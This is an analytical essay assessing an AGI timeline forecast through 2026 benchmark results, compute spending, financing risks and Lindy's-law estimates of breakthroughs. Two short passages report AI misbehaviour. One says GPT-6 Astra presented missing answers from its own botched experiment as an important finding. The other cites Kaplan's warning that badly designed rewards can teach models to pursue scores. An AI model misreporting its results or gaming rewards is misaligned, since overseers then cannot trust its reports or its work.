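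To classify a system that does a researcher's work only under human direction, it helps to ask what the direction consists of. Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, gives an example in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026). He asked the model to turn a notoriously hard literature course, which the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941 with 6,000 pages of reading, into an enjoyable website. He thought the result would have taken people months, and he found no major errors in it. But the first version was accurate and joyless, and the second was a childish game about ringing bells. The model made each correction in minutes, but it hadn't noticed any of the problems itself.

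Mollick directed the work by choosing the project and noticing when the result was bad. Quasi-AGI can still depend on people to choose the project, as many human research assistants do, and DPiepgrass expected people to supply the important ideas. Depending on people to notice bad results is a more serious shortcoming, because a system that can't tell when its work has gone wrong isn't really working alone.

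A system that cannot learn a new job over several months isn't real AGI, because growing into an unfamiliar role is part of the cognitive work that capable people do. It can still be quasi-AGI. DPiepgrass listed the inability to choose what to train on as one of LLMs' faults, but still expected them to lead to a competent assistant.

### The Remote Labor Index

The best available test of a digital assistant's competence is the Remote Labor Index, which researchers at the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built from 240 freelance projects that people had paid for. The projects span 23 categories, including architecture, game development, video production and data analysis. Most came from freelancers on Upwork, who sold the researchers their past work. Each project has a written brief, the files needed for the job and the finished work of a human professional. The median project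 took 11.5 hours and cost $200. The averages, 28.9 hours and $633, are much higher because a few projects were very large.

An AI agent receives the brief and the files and must deliver the finished product. Trained human evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The main score, the automation rate, is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good as the human's. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional. Their evaluators therefore make an overall judgement, and agree with one another more than 94% of the time.

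The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025, or about six projects. Some of the later scores come from *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the record to 4.17%, and by July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%. In November, Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% at high effort, according to Anthropic, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, thought Fable 5.2's gain alone showed that the model can do work that was previously impossible for AI.

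Some of the improvement in these scores since 2025 comes from better software around the models and larger budgets. In the July tests, a second agent acted as the client. It opened the files, checked them against the brief and returned faulty work until the work passed or the money ran out. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 per project and the other models $50. This doesn't count against quasi-AGI, which DPiepgrass expected to depend on this kind of addition. US export controls also interrupted the test, so the evaluators finished only 218 of Fable 5's 240 projects, but it would have scored 14.6% even if it had failed all the rest.

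As a test of quasi-AGI, the index is too hard in some ways and too easy in others. The human standard is a different specialist for nearly every project. No single person could match an architect, an animator and an audio producer, so a competent human assistant would also fail most of the projects. The researchers also left out back-end programming, a strength of current models, because their web platform couldn't easily evaluate it. On the other hand, many real jobs require talking to a client, waiting to see whether the work succeeds, or starting without all the necessary information, and the index includes no such projects.

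### Had quasi-AGI arrived by December 2026?

December 2026 is only about half a year into the forecast window for quasi-AGI, which runs from mid-2026 to mid-2030.

The case that quasi-AGI had already arrived is strongest in software. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures models by how long a human expert would need for the tasks they can complete. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded about half the time on tasks of around 12 hours. Two and a half months earlier, the best model had managed about five hours. In January, Cotra had expected 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought her forecasts for software were much too conservative.

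The 12-hour figure is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that errors in the human times could shift such estimates by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The growth rate was much more reliable, changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the time horizon doubles every four months. At that pace, 12 hours in February would become nearly 70 by December. Even starting from the low end of the interval, it would reach about 30 hours, or several working days.

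Models can also handle less orderly work. Mollick told Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn him $20,000 a year for no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. It considered 22 ideas and settled on a newsletter telling equipment sellers which parks and water systems local governments were planning. It then read the public agendas of 201 cities and counties to write the first issues. He would have been impressed to get this plan from a team of MBA students at the end of a semester. He stopped the experiment before the business launched, so the result is evidence that the model can plan well, but not that it can run a company. Overall, he judged Fable 5.2 to be "almost" AGI, using AGI to mean an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer.

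As for whether AI can do some AI research alone, it is already speeding up the work of at least one leading laboratory. Davidson (2026) wrote in *Updates from METR report* that AI was much better at AI research than he had realised.

Epoch AI, a research institute, provides the best evidence that quasi-AGI had not arrived. Its staff gave leading models tasks from their own work, such as planning a research project or designing a graphic, and held them to the standard for employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues consider this a failure because they would have rejected or sent back every piece of this work if a person had submitted it. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that the newer models hadn't met the standard either.

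The kind of failure matters as much as the score. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but allowed them too little space to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models' abilities. DPiepgrass expected quasi-AGI to be good at testing ideas but poor at coming up with them. At Epoch, the models showed somewhat the opposite pattern, suggesting promising research directions but having trouble turning them into workable experiments.

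METR found a similar weakness when it extended its tests to work that depends on judgement (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). The models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Epoch's standard is strict, however. Managers often send back a competent employee's first draft, and an assistant whose work needs correction can still save a lot of time. The 65% average also excludes one task, making a basic chart, which Epoch removed because Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first attempt and Epoch had begun using the model for that.

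On balance, quasi-AGI had arrived by December 2026, though in a very uneven form. DPiepgrass described a competent assistant that could do some research alone, and the best models fit that description in software and much of the work around it. They don't yet fit it in design, or wherever the hard part is noticing that something looks wrong. Someone who requires reliable work in every field could reasonably say quasi-AGI hasn't arrived, but the forecast window runs until mid-2030, and the best score on the Remote Labor Index more than doubled between July and November. A programmer might instead have called Opus 4.6 quasi-AGI in February 2026, a few months before the window opened, which would make the forecast slightly late. The dates were good on any of these readings, but they deserve only moderate credit because the window was four years wide and the comment gave no test for when quasi-AGI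 had arrived.

### New ideas without the expected breakthrough

The prediction that quasi-AGI probably wouldn't produce groundbreaking ideas has held up less well than the predicted dates. By late 2026, transformers with software additions had proved famous conjectures and solved open problems in physics, so in some fields they could do more than the definition of quasi-AGI allowed. One could defend the prediction by arguing that the second breakthrough had already happened without attracting much notice. The obvious candidate is reinforcement learning on chains of thought, the method that produced the reasoning models from o1-preview onward.

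Reinforcement learning came soon after the forecast, and progress sped up. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, calculates that the length of tasks models could complete grew about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year by the time of writing. The post predicts that growth will slow once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute spending, which implies that part of the gain came from rapid growth in spending on reinforcement learning. Davidson also gives reinforcement learning as an example of how AI progress became easier, separately from any increase in research effort. Reinforcement learning also overcame earlier LLMs' almost complete failure on the renamed block puzzles, which had looked like a fundamental limit.

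Other evidence suggests something more gradual. Greenblatt (2025) writes in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that he had thought much more reinforcement learning might bring a sudden leap in 2025. Companies did scale it up greatly, but he saw no very large jumps. The length of tasks that models could complete doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with every 185 days in 2024, which is faster but not a break with the past. This isn't decisive, because the effects of a major idea can be spread over many years of scaling, as the transformer's were.

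A bigger problem is that DPiepgrass expected the second breakthrough to produce real AGI, with fewer software additions. Reinforcement learning produced systems that still fail most freelance projects, and the ones that do best rely on critics, retries and other software around the model. DPiepgrass did allow that two ideas might amount to a breakthrough only in combination, so reinforcement learning could be one of them and some way of learning on the job the other. But that would be a new prediction, and nobody can test it until someone finds the second idea.

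DPiepgrass seems to have drawn the line between improvements and breakthroughs in the wrong place. A new way of training the same kind of network was enough to produce original results in mathematics, where a program can check whether an answer is right. The models' remaining weaknesses are mostly in work without such a check. For example, it is hard to reward a model for choosing a good research direction, because people may need months or years to find out whether the choice was good.

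## Funding as a reason for short timelines

DPiepgrass's first reason for expecting AGI soon was that a lot of money was going into the field. Spending has since grown enormously, but it brings AGI closer only if money can buy what is still missing. Money mainly pays for computing power for larger training runs, computing power for experiments, and more researchers, and each would bring AGI closer for a different reason.

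### What the money buys

Spending on larger training runs brings AGI closer if bigger runs give models the abilities they lack. Aschenbrenner believed they would, but DPiepgrass thought that scaling up the same approach would lead only to quasi-AGI. If DPiepgrass is right, larger runs are a reason to expect a good assistant within 2 to 6 years, but not to expect real AGI to follow.

Researchers rarely know in advance which change to a network or its training will help, so they train many smaller models and compare the results. Extra hardware for these experiments brings AGI closer if researchers can find the missing idea by trial and error and a shortage of hardware is limiting how much they can try.

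The size of the experiments also matters. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses improvements that barely help small models, or even harm them, but become more useful as training compute grows. He illustrates this with invented numbers for "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the network for each word. In his example, it makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁵. If the second breakthrough is like this, a researcher with a small budget could test it, see almost no benefit and drop it.

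Hiring more researchers helps if they try different ideas and if good ideas don't all come from a few exceptional people. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in early 2025, though many of them sell or maintain products.

Researchers and experiments also limit each other, since ideas are of little use until someone tests them. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, expresses this with a formula from Greenblatt, in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

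(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

Under this formula, doubling the labour alone speeds up progress by 46%, doubling the compute alone speeds it up by 37%, and doubling both doubles the pace. The exponents are assumptions, but Tadepalli's main conclusion doesn't depend on them. METR had estimated that AI caused 80% of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli argues that the share falls below half if Anthropic also expanded its research compute as much as its faster researchers would justify. If it did, money for experiments has contributed more to recent progress than METR's estimate implies.

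### Spending in 2024 and 2026

Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023. In the third quarter of 2026 it spent nearly $10 billion, an annual rate of close to $40 billion, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Fourfold annual growth implies that Anthropic was spending a little under $2 billion a year in mid-2024. OpenAI's compute spending has tripled each year.

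Much of the money now comes from borrowing. In 2024, Google, Microsoft and Meta each made $50–100 billion in profit, enough to pay for any training run then under way. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the Bank of England expects the largest cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026. That is more than double the 2025 total and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. These companies' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments now exceed $4 trillion.

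The laboratories have also taken in far more money from investors and customers. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares in November 2026, in the largest initial public offering on record. OpenAI's revenue was about $4 billion in all of 2024. The Next Web reported that OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, with an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion.

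A great deal of money is clearly going into AI now, but it is harder to tell how much progress a twentyfold increase in spending buys.

### Better algorithms on modest training runs

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published figures directly relevant to this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He was replying to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had proposed that laboratories pace themselves by "pretraining loss". Kaplan explains that this loss measures how well a model can compress text before reinforcement learning, and a lower loss means better prediction.

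Kaplan wrote that better algorithms had been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. In a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, could have used more, since the claim covers only "most" of the models.

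Even so, the number is surprisingly low. Outside estimates put the training compute of GPT-4, released in March 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so most of the 2026 Claude models used less than five times as much. At Aschenbrenner's rate of half an order of magnitude a year, training compute would have grown about thirtyfold in three years.

It also implies that the final training of a typical model accounts for a small part of compute spending. GPT-4's final run probably cost about $40 million. At the same price per operation, 10²⁶ operations would cost $200 million, or half a percent of what Anthropic now spends on compute in a year, and chips have become cheaper since. Some of the rest goes to serving customers, and much of what remains goes to research. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. 机器之心 explains that laboratories need huge amounts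 of compute for experiments, reinforcement learning and synthetic data, which is training material produced by models.

Kaplan's two statements are compatible, because laboratories use compute to find the better algorithms. The statements also fit DPiepgrass's argument better than Aschenbrenner's. If the recent gains came mostly from ideas, then money helps mainly by paying for the search for them, and DPiepgrass may have been right that people overestimate how big a machine AGI requires.

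The scores of individual models also support Kaplan. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pretraining loss, but o1 scored 142.5 on Anthropic's index of general capability and GPT-4o only 127. GPT-4.5 had a clearly better loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. o1 and o3 did better because of reinforcement learning on chains of thought, which someone had to invent before anyone could pay to scale it up. METR estimates that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen 4 to 10 times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) notes that measures of capability did not speed up to match, and that researchers disagree about why.

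The contributions of compute and algorithms are hard to separate. In Davidson's example, an algorithmic improvement quadruples efficiency in a large training run but does almost nothing in a small one. Some of the gain is then due to the hardware that made the large run possible, and attributing all of it to the algorithm understates how much money mattered.

### Ideas get harder to find

Economists have studied how much progress research spending buys in other fields. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb compared the pace of progress in several industries with the research effort behind it. They measured effort as the effective number of researchers, which is research spending divided by the wages of skilled workers.

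Computer chips are their best-known case. For decades, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, a steady growth rate of roughly 35% a year. The industry kept up that rate only by hiring more researchers, and by 2014 it needed about 18 times as many effective researchers as in the early 1970s. Each researcher was therefore contributing about one-eighteenth as much to the growth rate. Research productivity had fallen by nearly 7% a year over 43 years, halving roughly every decade.

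Spending on AI also seems to have diminishing returns. Anthropic's compute spending has grown about twentyfold since mid-2024. Over roughly the same period, the doubling time of METR's measure of task length has fallen from about 185 days to about 120, so progress on that measure is about one and a half times as fast. This comparison is crude, because some of the money is spent on serving customers and each doubling of task length may be a bigger achievement than the one before. But it doesn't support the expectation that a twentyfold increase in spending will make progress anywhere near twenty times as fast.

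The finding applies less clearly to a single breakthrough, because Bloom and his colleagues studied the average yield of many ideas, most of them small. Finding other ideas doesn't make a particular missing idea harder to find, and better tools may make it easier. But researchers usually try the easy ideas first, so each year that a large, well-funded field looks for the missing idea and fails is some evidence that it is hard to find.

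### Money follows what already sells

Funding could even delay the discovery if it goes to the wrong research. Investors want products, and LLMs sell, so most of the new money pays for improving LLMs. If the missing idea lies elsewhere, much of that spending doesn't help find it.

Alternatives to LLMs may nevertheless have more money than before, because total research funding has grown so much. If their share fell from a fifth in 2024 to a twentieth now, while the total grew twentyfold, they would have five times as much money as they did then. These shares are invented, but investors have put large sums into laboratories that work on such alternatives.

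It is harder to increase the number of talented researchers than the amount of funding. A researcher who joins an LLM company for a very high salary stops working on something else, and training a replacement takes years. Research outside the main approach could therefore shrink even as its budget grows. Heavy spending on AI can also raise the cost of capital for everyone else. Morningstar reports that the Bank of England thinks demand for capital from AI may be pushing up real interest rates around the world.

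The most important new idea since the forecast, reinforcement learning on chains of thought, has come from within the dominant approach. This weakens the claim that concentrated funding stifles discovery in general. But it does little to support short timelines if the second breakthrough requires a different kind of network, since a company that succeeds by improving transformers has little reason to look for one.

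### Why spending growth must slow around 2030

Some people who expect AGI soon also argue that AGI will come either by about 2030 or much later, because spending can't keep growing at its current rate. If Anthropic's compute spending kept quadrupling every year, it would rise from $40 billion a year in late 2026 to about $10 trillion a year in late 2030, roughly a third of current US GDP.

Physical limits also apply. At the rate of chip sales in early 2025, AI chips would use at least 4% of US electricity by 2028, and ten times as many chips would use at least 40%. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures the leading AI chips, could comfortably have made five times as many as it did then, but making fifty times as many would have been very hard. The number of researchers can't keep doubling every year or two for long either, unless AI takes over much of their work.

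A slowdown would greatly delay further progress. Between GPT-2 and GPT-4, more compute and better algorithms together increased "effective compute", the amount of compute that would have produced the same result with the old algorithms, about 300,000-fold. Another increase of that size would take about five years if compute grows fourfold and algorithms improve threefold each year, but more than fifteen if each grows by only 50% a year.

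On this argument, the chance that AGI arrives in a given year, if it hasn't arrived already, is highest while spending is growing quickly. If AGI has not arrived by the early 2030s, that chance should then fall.

Whether the yearly chance of AGI would fall after 2030 depends on what AGI requires. If it requires reaching some unknown level of effective compute, the argument works well, because companies would reach new levels much more slowly after 2030. If it requires finding an idea, as DPiepgrass thought, the number of researchers and the amount of hardware they have should matter more than how fast either is growing. After 2030 there would be more of both than ever, even if neither was still increasing. The yearly chance would level off, and fall only if researchers had already tried the more promising ideas.

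Kaplan's figures make the limits on individual training runs look less important than they did in early 2025. He thinks a developer may be able to stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ operations in any one run. But limits on total spending still apply because experiments also need hardware, so a slowdown around 2030 remains likely. The case for a sharp drop in the yearly chance of AGI is weaker.

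### If investment falls

Investment could also fall suddenly, as DPiepgrass acknowledged in the postscript to the forecast. He mentioned copyright lawsuits and unreliable models as dangers, but by late 2026 the way companies were financing the boom had become a more obvious one.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, calls this financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". It is circular when, for example, a chip maker invests in an AI company that uses the money to buy chips. It is opaque partly because companies often borrow through separate legal entities, and the large cloud companies guarantee the payments without showing the debt on their own balance sheets. The Bank thinks these links make it more likely that trouble in one part of the system will spread to others.

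AI share prices had already swung sharply. Morningstar reported that companies in the Nasdaq Composite index lost more than $4 trillion in market value in the week before the Bank published its report, though prices then partly recovered. The Bank warned that the commitments could come under strain if investors lowered their expectations of future AI revenue. This could happen even if models keep improving, because revenue has to grow fast enough to pay for rapidly growing debt.

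The Bank of England's warning is good evidence that a fall in AI revenue expectations would do more damage now than in 2024, when much less of the spending depended on debt. It is not a forecast of a crash. The Bank also reports that AI investment has supported global growth and that the recent falls had little effect on other markets, and it expects AI companies to need even more financing in 2027.

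A drop in outside funding would hurt some laboratories more than others. OpenAI's losses exceeded its revenue in the third quarter, so it depends on outside money. Even without any revenue, Anthropic's $81 billion would cover about two years of its compute spending at the current rate, or about one year if that spending keeps quadrupling.

A crash would probably delay AGI by years rather than decades. Existing data centres would keep running under new owners, and cheaper computing time might help researchers who can't afford it now. If spending fell by half for three years and the rate of discovery fell in proportion, the delay would be a year and a half. It would be shorter if spending has diminishing returns, and longer if skilled teams broke up or if AGI depends on continued growth in compute. A delay of one or two years matters to a forecast of AGI in 2028, but makes little difference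 to one that extends to 2039.

### If companies spend it badly

DPiepgrass's other worry was that executives would pass over promising research. Companies have done better than that since 2024. They quickly adopted reinforcement learning on chains of thought, and most of the 2026 Claude models improved without enormous training runs, so Anthropic was clearly working on efficiency.

But companies may be putting too much effort into what is easy to score. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are practice tasks with a built-in way of rewarding success. Kaplan warns that even one badly designed reward can teach a model to pursue scores instead of doing what its developers wanted. He raises this as a safety problem, but it also affects timelines, because more practice on tasks that a program can check may do little for the models' weaknesses elsewhere.

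The postscript left out the possibility that well-funded companies might choose to slow down. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend. A six-week delay hardly affects a forecast measured in years. Pachocki's proposal could matter much more, because each laboratory would commit not to pass an agreed limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Under such a commitment, extra funding for larger models would not bring AGI closer until the safety research had caught up.

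## The claim that one breakthrough is enough

DPiepgrass's second reason for expecting AGI soon was that only one researcher needs to find the missing idea. Taken literally, this is true of almost any discovery, and it explains why having more researchers speeds up the search. If groups search independently and each has the same small chance of success per year, doubling the number of groups halves the average time to find the idea.

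The one-breakthrough argument supports a forecast of 1 to 15 years only if four assumptions hold. Researchers must be missing one idea, not several. That idea must be no bigger an advance than the transformer, which DPiepgrass used as the measure. One person or a small team must be able to find it, and a working AGI must follow soon after the discovery.

### Scott Alexander's estimate

In May 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander put numbers on a similar argument in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. He was answering people who say that LLMs can never become AGI, and that AGI is too far away to worry about because it needs a "new paradigm". He accepts for the sake of argument that a new paradigm is needed, but disputes that the conclusion follows.

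Alexander lists the advances that led to today's LLMs: neural networks in the 1950s, the multi-layer perceptron (a network with several layers) in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022, and chain-of-thought reasoning in 2024. He then asks how far back in this sequence AGI would branch off. He thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks, because the human brain is one, and will probably use deep learning. Sceptics usually say the field went wrong at the transformer. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks the first AGIs may use deep learning but not LLMs, while the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects them to combine deep learning with something else.

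The missing advance might then be about as big as the transformer, which was nine years old in 2026, or deep learning, which was sixteen. To estimate the wait, Alexander uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will continue for about as long as it already has. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* he calls this the default assumption "in conditions of true ignorance", and gives the example of a geyser that last erupted 100,000 years ago, which few people would wait to see erupt again.

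The law follows from assuming that we live at a random moment in the gap between one breakthrough and the next. If the last one came *a* years ago and the next will come in *t* years, the fraction of the gap behind us is *a*/(*a* + *t*). Every fraction from 0 to 1 is equally likely, so the chance of waiting longer than *t* years is

*a* / (*a* + *t*).

For the transformer, *a* is 9. The chance of waiting more than three years for the next such advance is 9/12, or 75%, so the chance that it comes within three years is 25%. The chance that it comes within nine years is 50%. For deep learning, *a* is 16, and the chance reaches 25% after 16/3 years, or a little over five. Even counting from the transformer, there is a 10% chance of waiting more than 81 years.

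Alexander concludes that people who insist that AGI needs a new paradigm should still give it a 25% chance of arriving in the next three to five years. That is enough for his argument, because a 25% chance is still worth worrying about. DPiepgrass's forecast implies that AGI will probably arrive by 2039, so it needs a higher chance of a breakthrough. The formula gives a 59% chance of another transformer-sized advance in the 13 years from 2026, and a 45% chance of one the size of deep learning.

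### What the estimate depends on

The result depends heavily on which past event the formula counts from. Alexander chose two from his list, but the same formula works with the others.

| Last comparable advance | Years before 2026 | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | Chance within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer perceptron (1967) | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 8% |
| Deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 24% |
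| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 36% |
| Training on human feedback (2022) | 4 | 16 months | 4 years | 56% |
| Chain of thought (2024) | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 71% |

Someone who thinks AGI needs an advance no bigger than chain-of-thought reasoning should therefore expect it almost immediately, while someone who thinks the field went wrong in the 1960s should expect to wait most of a lifetime. The formula doesn't show which of them is right, because it only converts an opinion about the size of the missing idea into a number of years.

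The law's "about as much longer" also has more than one reasonable reading. Alexander's percentages treat the elapsed time as the median of the remaining wait. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper on how long signals from alien technology might last, instead makes the average remaining time proportional to the age. If that average equals the age, the chance of waiting longer than *t* years becomes (*a*/(*a* + *t*))². Counting from the transformer, the median wait is then less than four years instead of nine.

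We can test the rule on Alexander's own dates. In 1976, nine years after the multi-layer perceptron, it would have given even odds of another landmark by 1985, but the next one on his list came in 2010. In 2016, six years after deep learning took off, it would have given even odds by 2022, and the transformer arrived in 2017. The first forecast was much too early and the second somewhat late, about what we should expect from a rule that uses so little information.

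The gap from 1967 to 2010 is long partly because Alexander's list, offered only as "something like" the landmark discoveries, is incomplete. It omits backpropagation, the standard method for training networks with several layers, which became widely known in 1986. It also omits the long short-term memory network (LSTM) of 1997, which dominated language processing before the transformer. With these included, the gaps between 1967 and 2017 range from 7 to 19 years. The recent entries are closer together than the old ones. Progress may have sped up, or people may notice smaller advances when they are recent.

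Alexander considers the objection that the easy discoveries come first, so the next one should take longer. He replies that fields gain researchers as they age, which keeps the time between advances roughly constant, and that AI has grown faster than almost any field before it. He therefore regards Lindy's law as an upper bound on the wait. His reply is plausible and fits the finding by Bloom and his colleagues that the chip industry kept up a steady pace by hiring many more researchers. But if advances come at a constant rate, Lindy's law is the wrong formula, because it makes the remaining wait grow as time passes, while a constant rate keeps it the same. Under Lindy's law, if no breakthrough has come by 2029, the even-odds date moves from 2035 to 2041.

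A larger gap in the argument is that it estimates when some advance of a certain size will come, but AGI needs the specific advance that supplies what LLMs lack. The next idea as big as the transformer might make models much cheaper to train without helping them learn on the job.

### One missing idea or several

In *A Bear Case* (2025), Thane Ruthenis made a forecast much like DPiepgrass's. He argued that no known way of improving LLMs would lead to AGI. More training on text would keep improving prediction, but better prediction would have less and less to do with general intelligence. Reinforcement learning would make models dependable in certain settings, but this would not carry over to work that is hard to check. He thought real agency requires staying on course through a long task even after it has become far more complicated than anything the model has memorised, and he saw almost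 no progress on that.

He still expected someone to find a different approach, probably in the 2030s. He thought it might be a slight change to the LLM design or something completely new. He thought not many insights were missing, and guessed 5 to 15 years. When a reader asked where the date came from, he said he had estimated how many new ideas were needed and how big they were. Another commenter objected that it wasn't clear one breakthrough would be enough, and thought a wait of decades was plausible, though perhaps less than 50% likely.

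Part of Ruthenis's case has weakened since. The best models now complete far more of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index than they did in 2025, even though no program can check most of those projects. That is hard to reconcile with his prediction that models would "reliably fall flat on their faces" outside the settings they had trained in. METR and Epoch AI both found that models judge their own work poorly, which is closer to what he expected.

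Marcus has been arguing for longer that AI needs a paradigm shift. In 2022 Alexander gave a 60% chance that AGI would need one, and a 34% chance that it would need symbol manipulation, which means using rules to operate on explicit statements. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus put those chances at 90% and 80%. He relied partly on BIG-bench, a large collection of tests with 442 authors, which had just shown that bigger models improved on many tasks but not all. The BIG-bench paper concluded that some of the remaining problems would need new approaches, not only scale. That conclusion has held up fairly well, because the models that later overcame the planning and puzzle failures of 2024 had a new kind of training as well as more compute.

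It is less clear what would count as a shift. Marcus would accept a system that has an LLM as only one component and can store explicit statements in a memory and read them back. The agents of 2026 come close to this description, since they keep notes, search them and run programs, and no single discovery comparable to the transformer produced them. In 2022, one of his readers was already asking whether a transformer with an external memory qualified. If it did, Marcus could be right that AGI needs a paradigm shift, and that shift could already have happened.

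His essay also gives a reason to expect that more than one breakthrough will be needed. He cites a list of open challenges from LeCun and says that any one of them might require a paradigm shift by itself. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, likewise treats generalisation and reliability as separate problems. It illustrates the generalisation problem with MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned 57 Atari games but could not play a 58th. The best LLMs have since learned the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, so generalisation has turned out to be more tractable than the MuZero example suggests.

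Several unsolved problems can share one cause, so a list of them doesn't show how many ideas are missing. In 2024, planning, novel puzzles and advanced mathematics looked like separate weaknesses, but reinforcement learning on chains of thought greatly improved all three. Learning on the job and noticing when one's own work has gone wrong might also have a common solution, or they might need separate ones, and timelines depend heavily on which is true.

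If breakthroughs come at a constant average rate of one every nine years, the chance of at least one in *t* years is 1 − e^(−*t*/9), and the chance of at least two is 1 − e^(−*t*/9)(1 + *t*/9). Over five years, these chances are 43% and 11%.

| Ideas needed | Chance within 5 years | Chance within 15 years | Even odds after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 43% | 81% | 6 years |
| Two, found at the same time by separate efforts | 18% | 66% | 11 years |
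| Two, one after the other | 11% | 50% | 15 years |
| Three, one after the other | 2% | 23% | 24 years |

The row for separate efforts assumes that each idea has its own searchers, who find it at the same average rate. That is reasonable if people already know about both problems, but not if the second becomes visible only after someone has solved the first. The rate of one per nine years is a guess based on a single unfinished gap, but comparing the rows is still informative. Needing a second idea cuts the chance of success within five years to about a quarter, a larger effect than switching Alexander's clock from the transformer to deep learning.

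DPiepgrass allowed that the breakthrough might instead be a pair of smaller ideas. Each may be easier to find, so the row for two full-sized breakthroughs is probably too pessimistic for that case. If a second idea is needed, the 15-year forecast could still be right, but a five-year forecast probably would not be.

### How large past ideas were

Researchers measure the size of an algorithmic idea by how much compute it saves. One study estimated that better algorithms made language models about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) later tried to find out which ideas produced that gain.

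In one study, researchers trained small models, removed one improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute the model then needed. Most changes saved less than half the compute. Together, all the tested changes, including the move from LSTMs to transformers, made a small model only 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped.

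The researchers then trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grows with scale. Extrapolating to the compute budgets of 2023, they estimated that switching from LSTMs to transformers multiplied efficiency by about 352. Chinchilla scaling, a 2022 correction to how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training data, contributed another factor of 3.7, and everything else they counted contributed 2.6. The product is roughly 3,360, or just under twelve doublings of efficiency. The transformer accounts for 72% of those doublings, and the two large changes together account for 88%.

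This is good evidence that a few ideas can matter far more than all the rest, but the exact shares are uncertain. The transformers in the scaling experiments had at most 29 million parameters, so the figure of 352 relies on a long extrapolation. The total also falls short of the earlier estimate by a factor of 6.5. The gap could come from better data or from many small innovations that the study didn't cover. The study stops in 2023 and leaves out training for reasoning.

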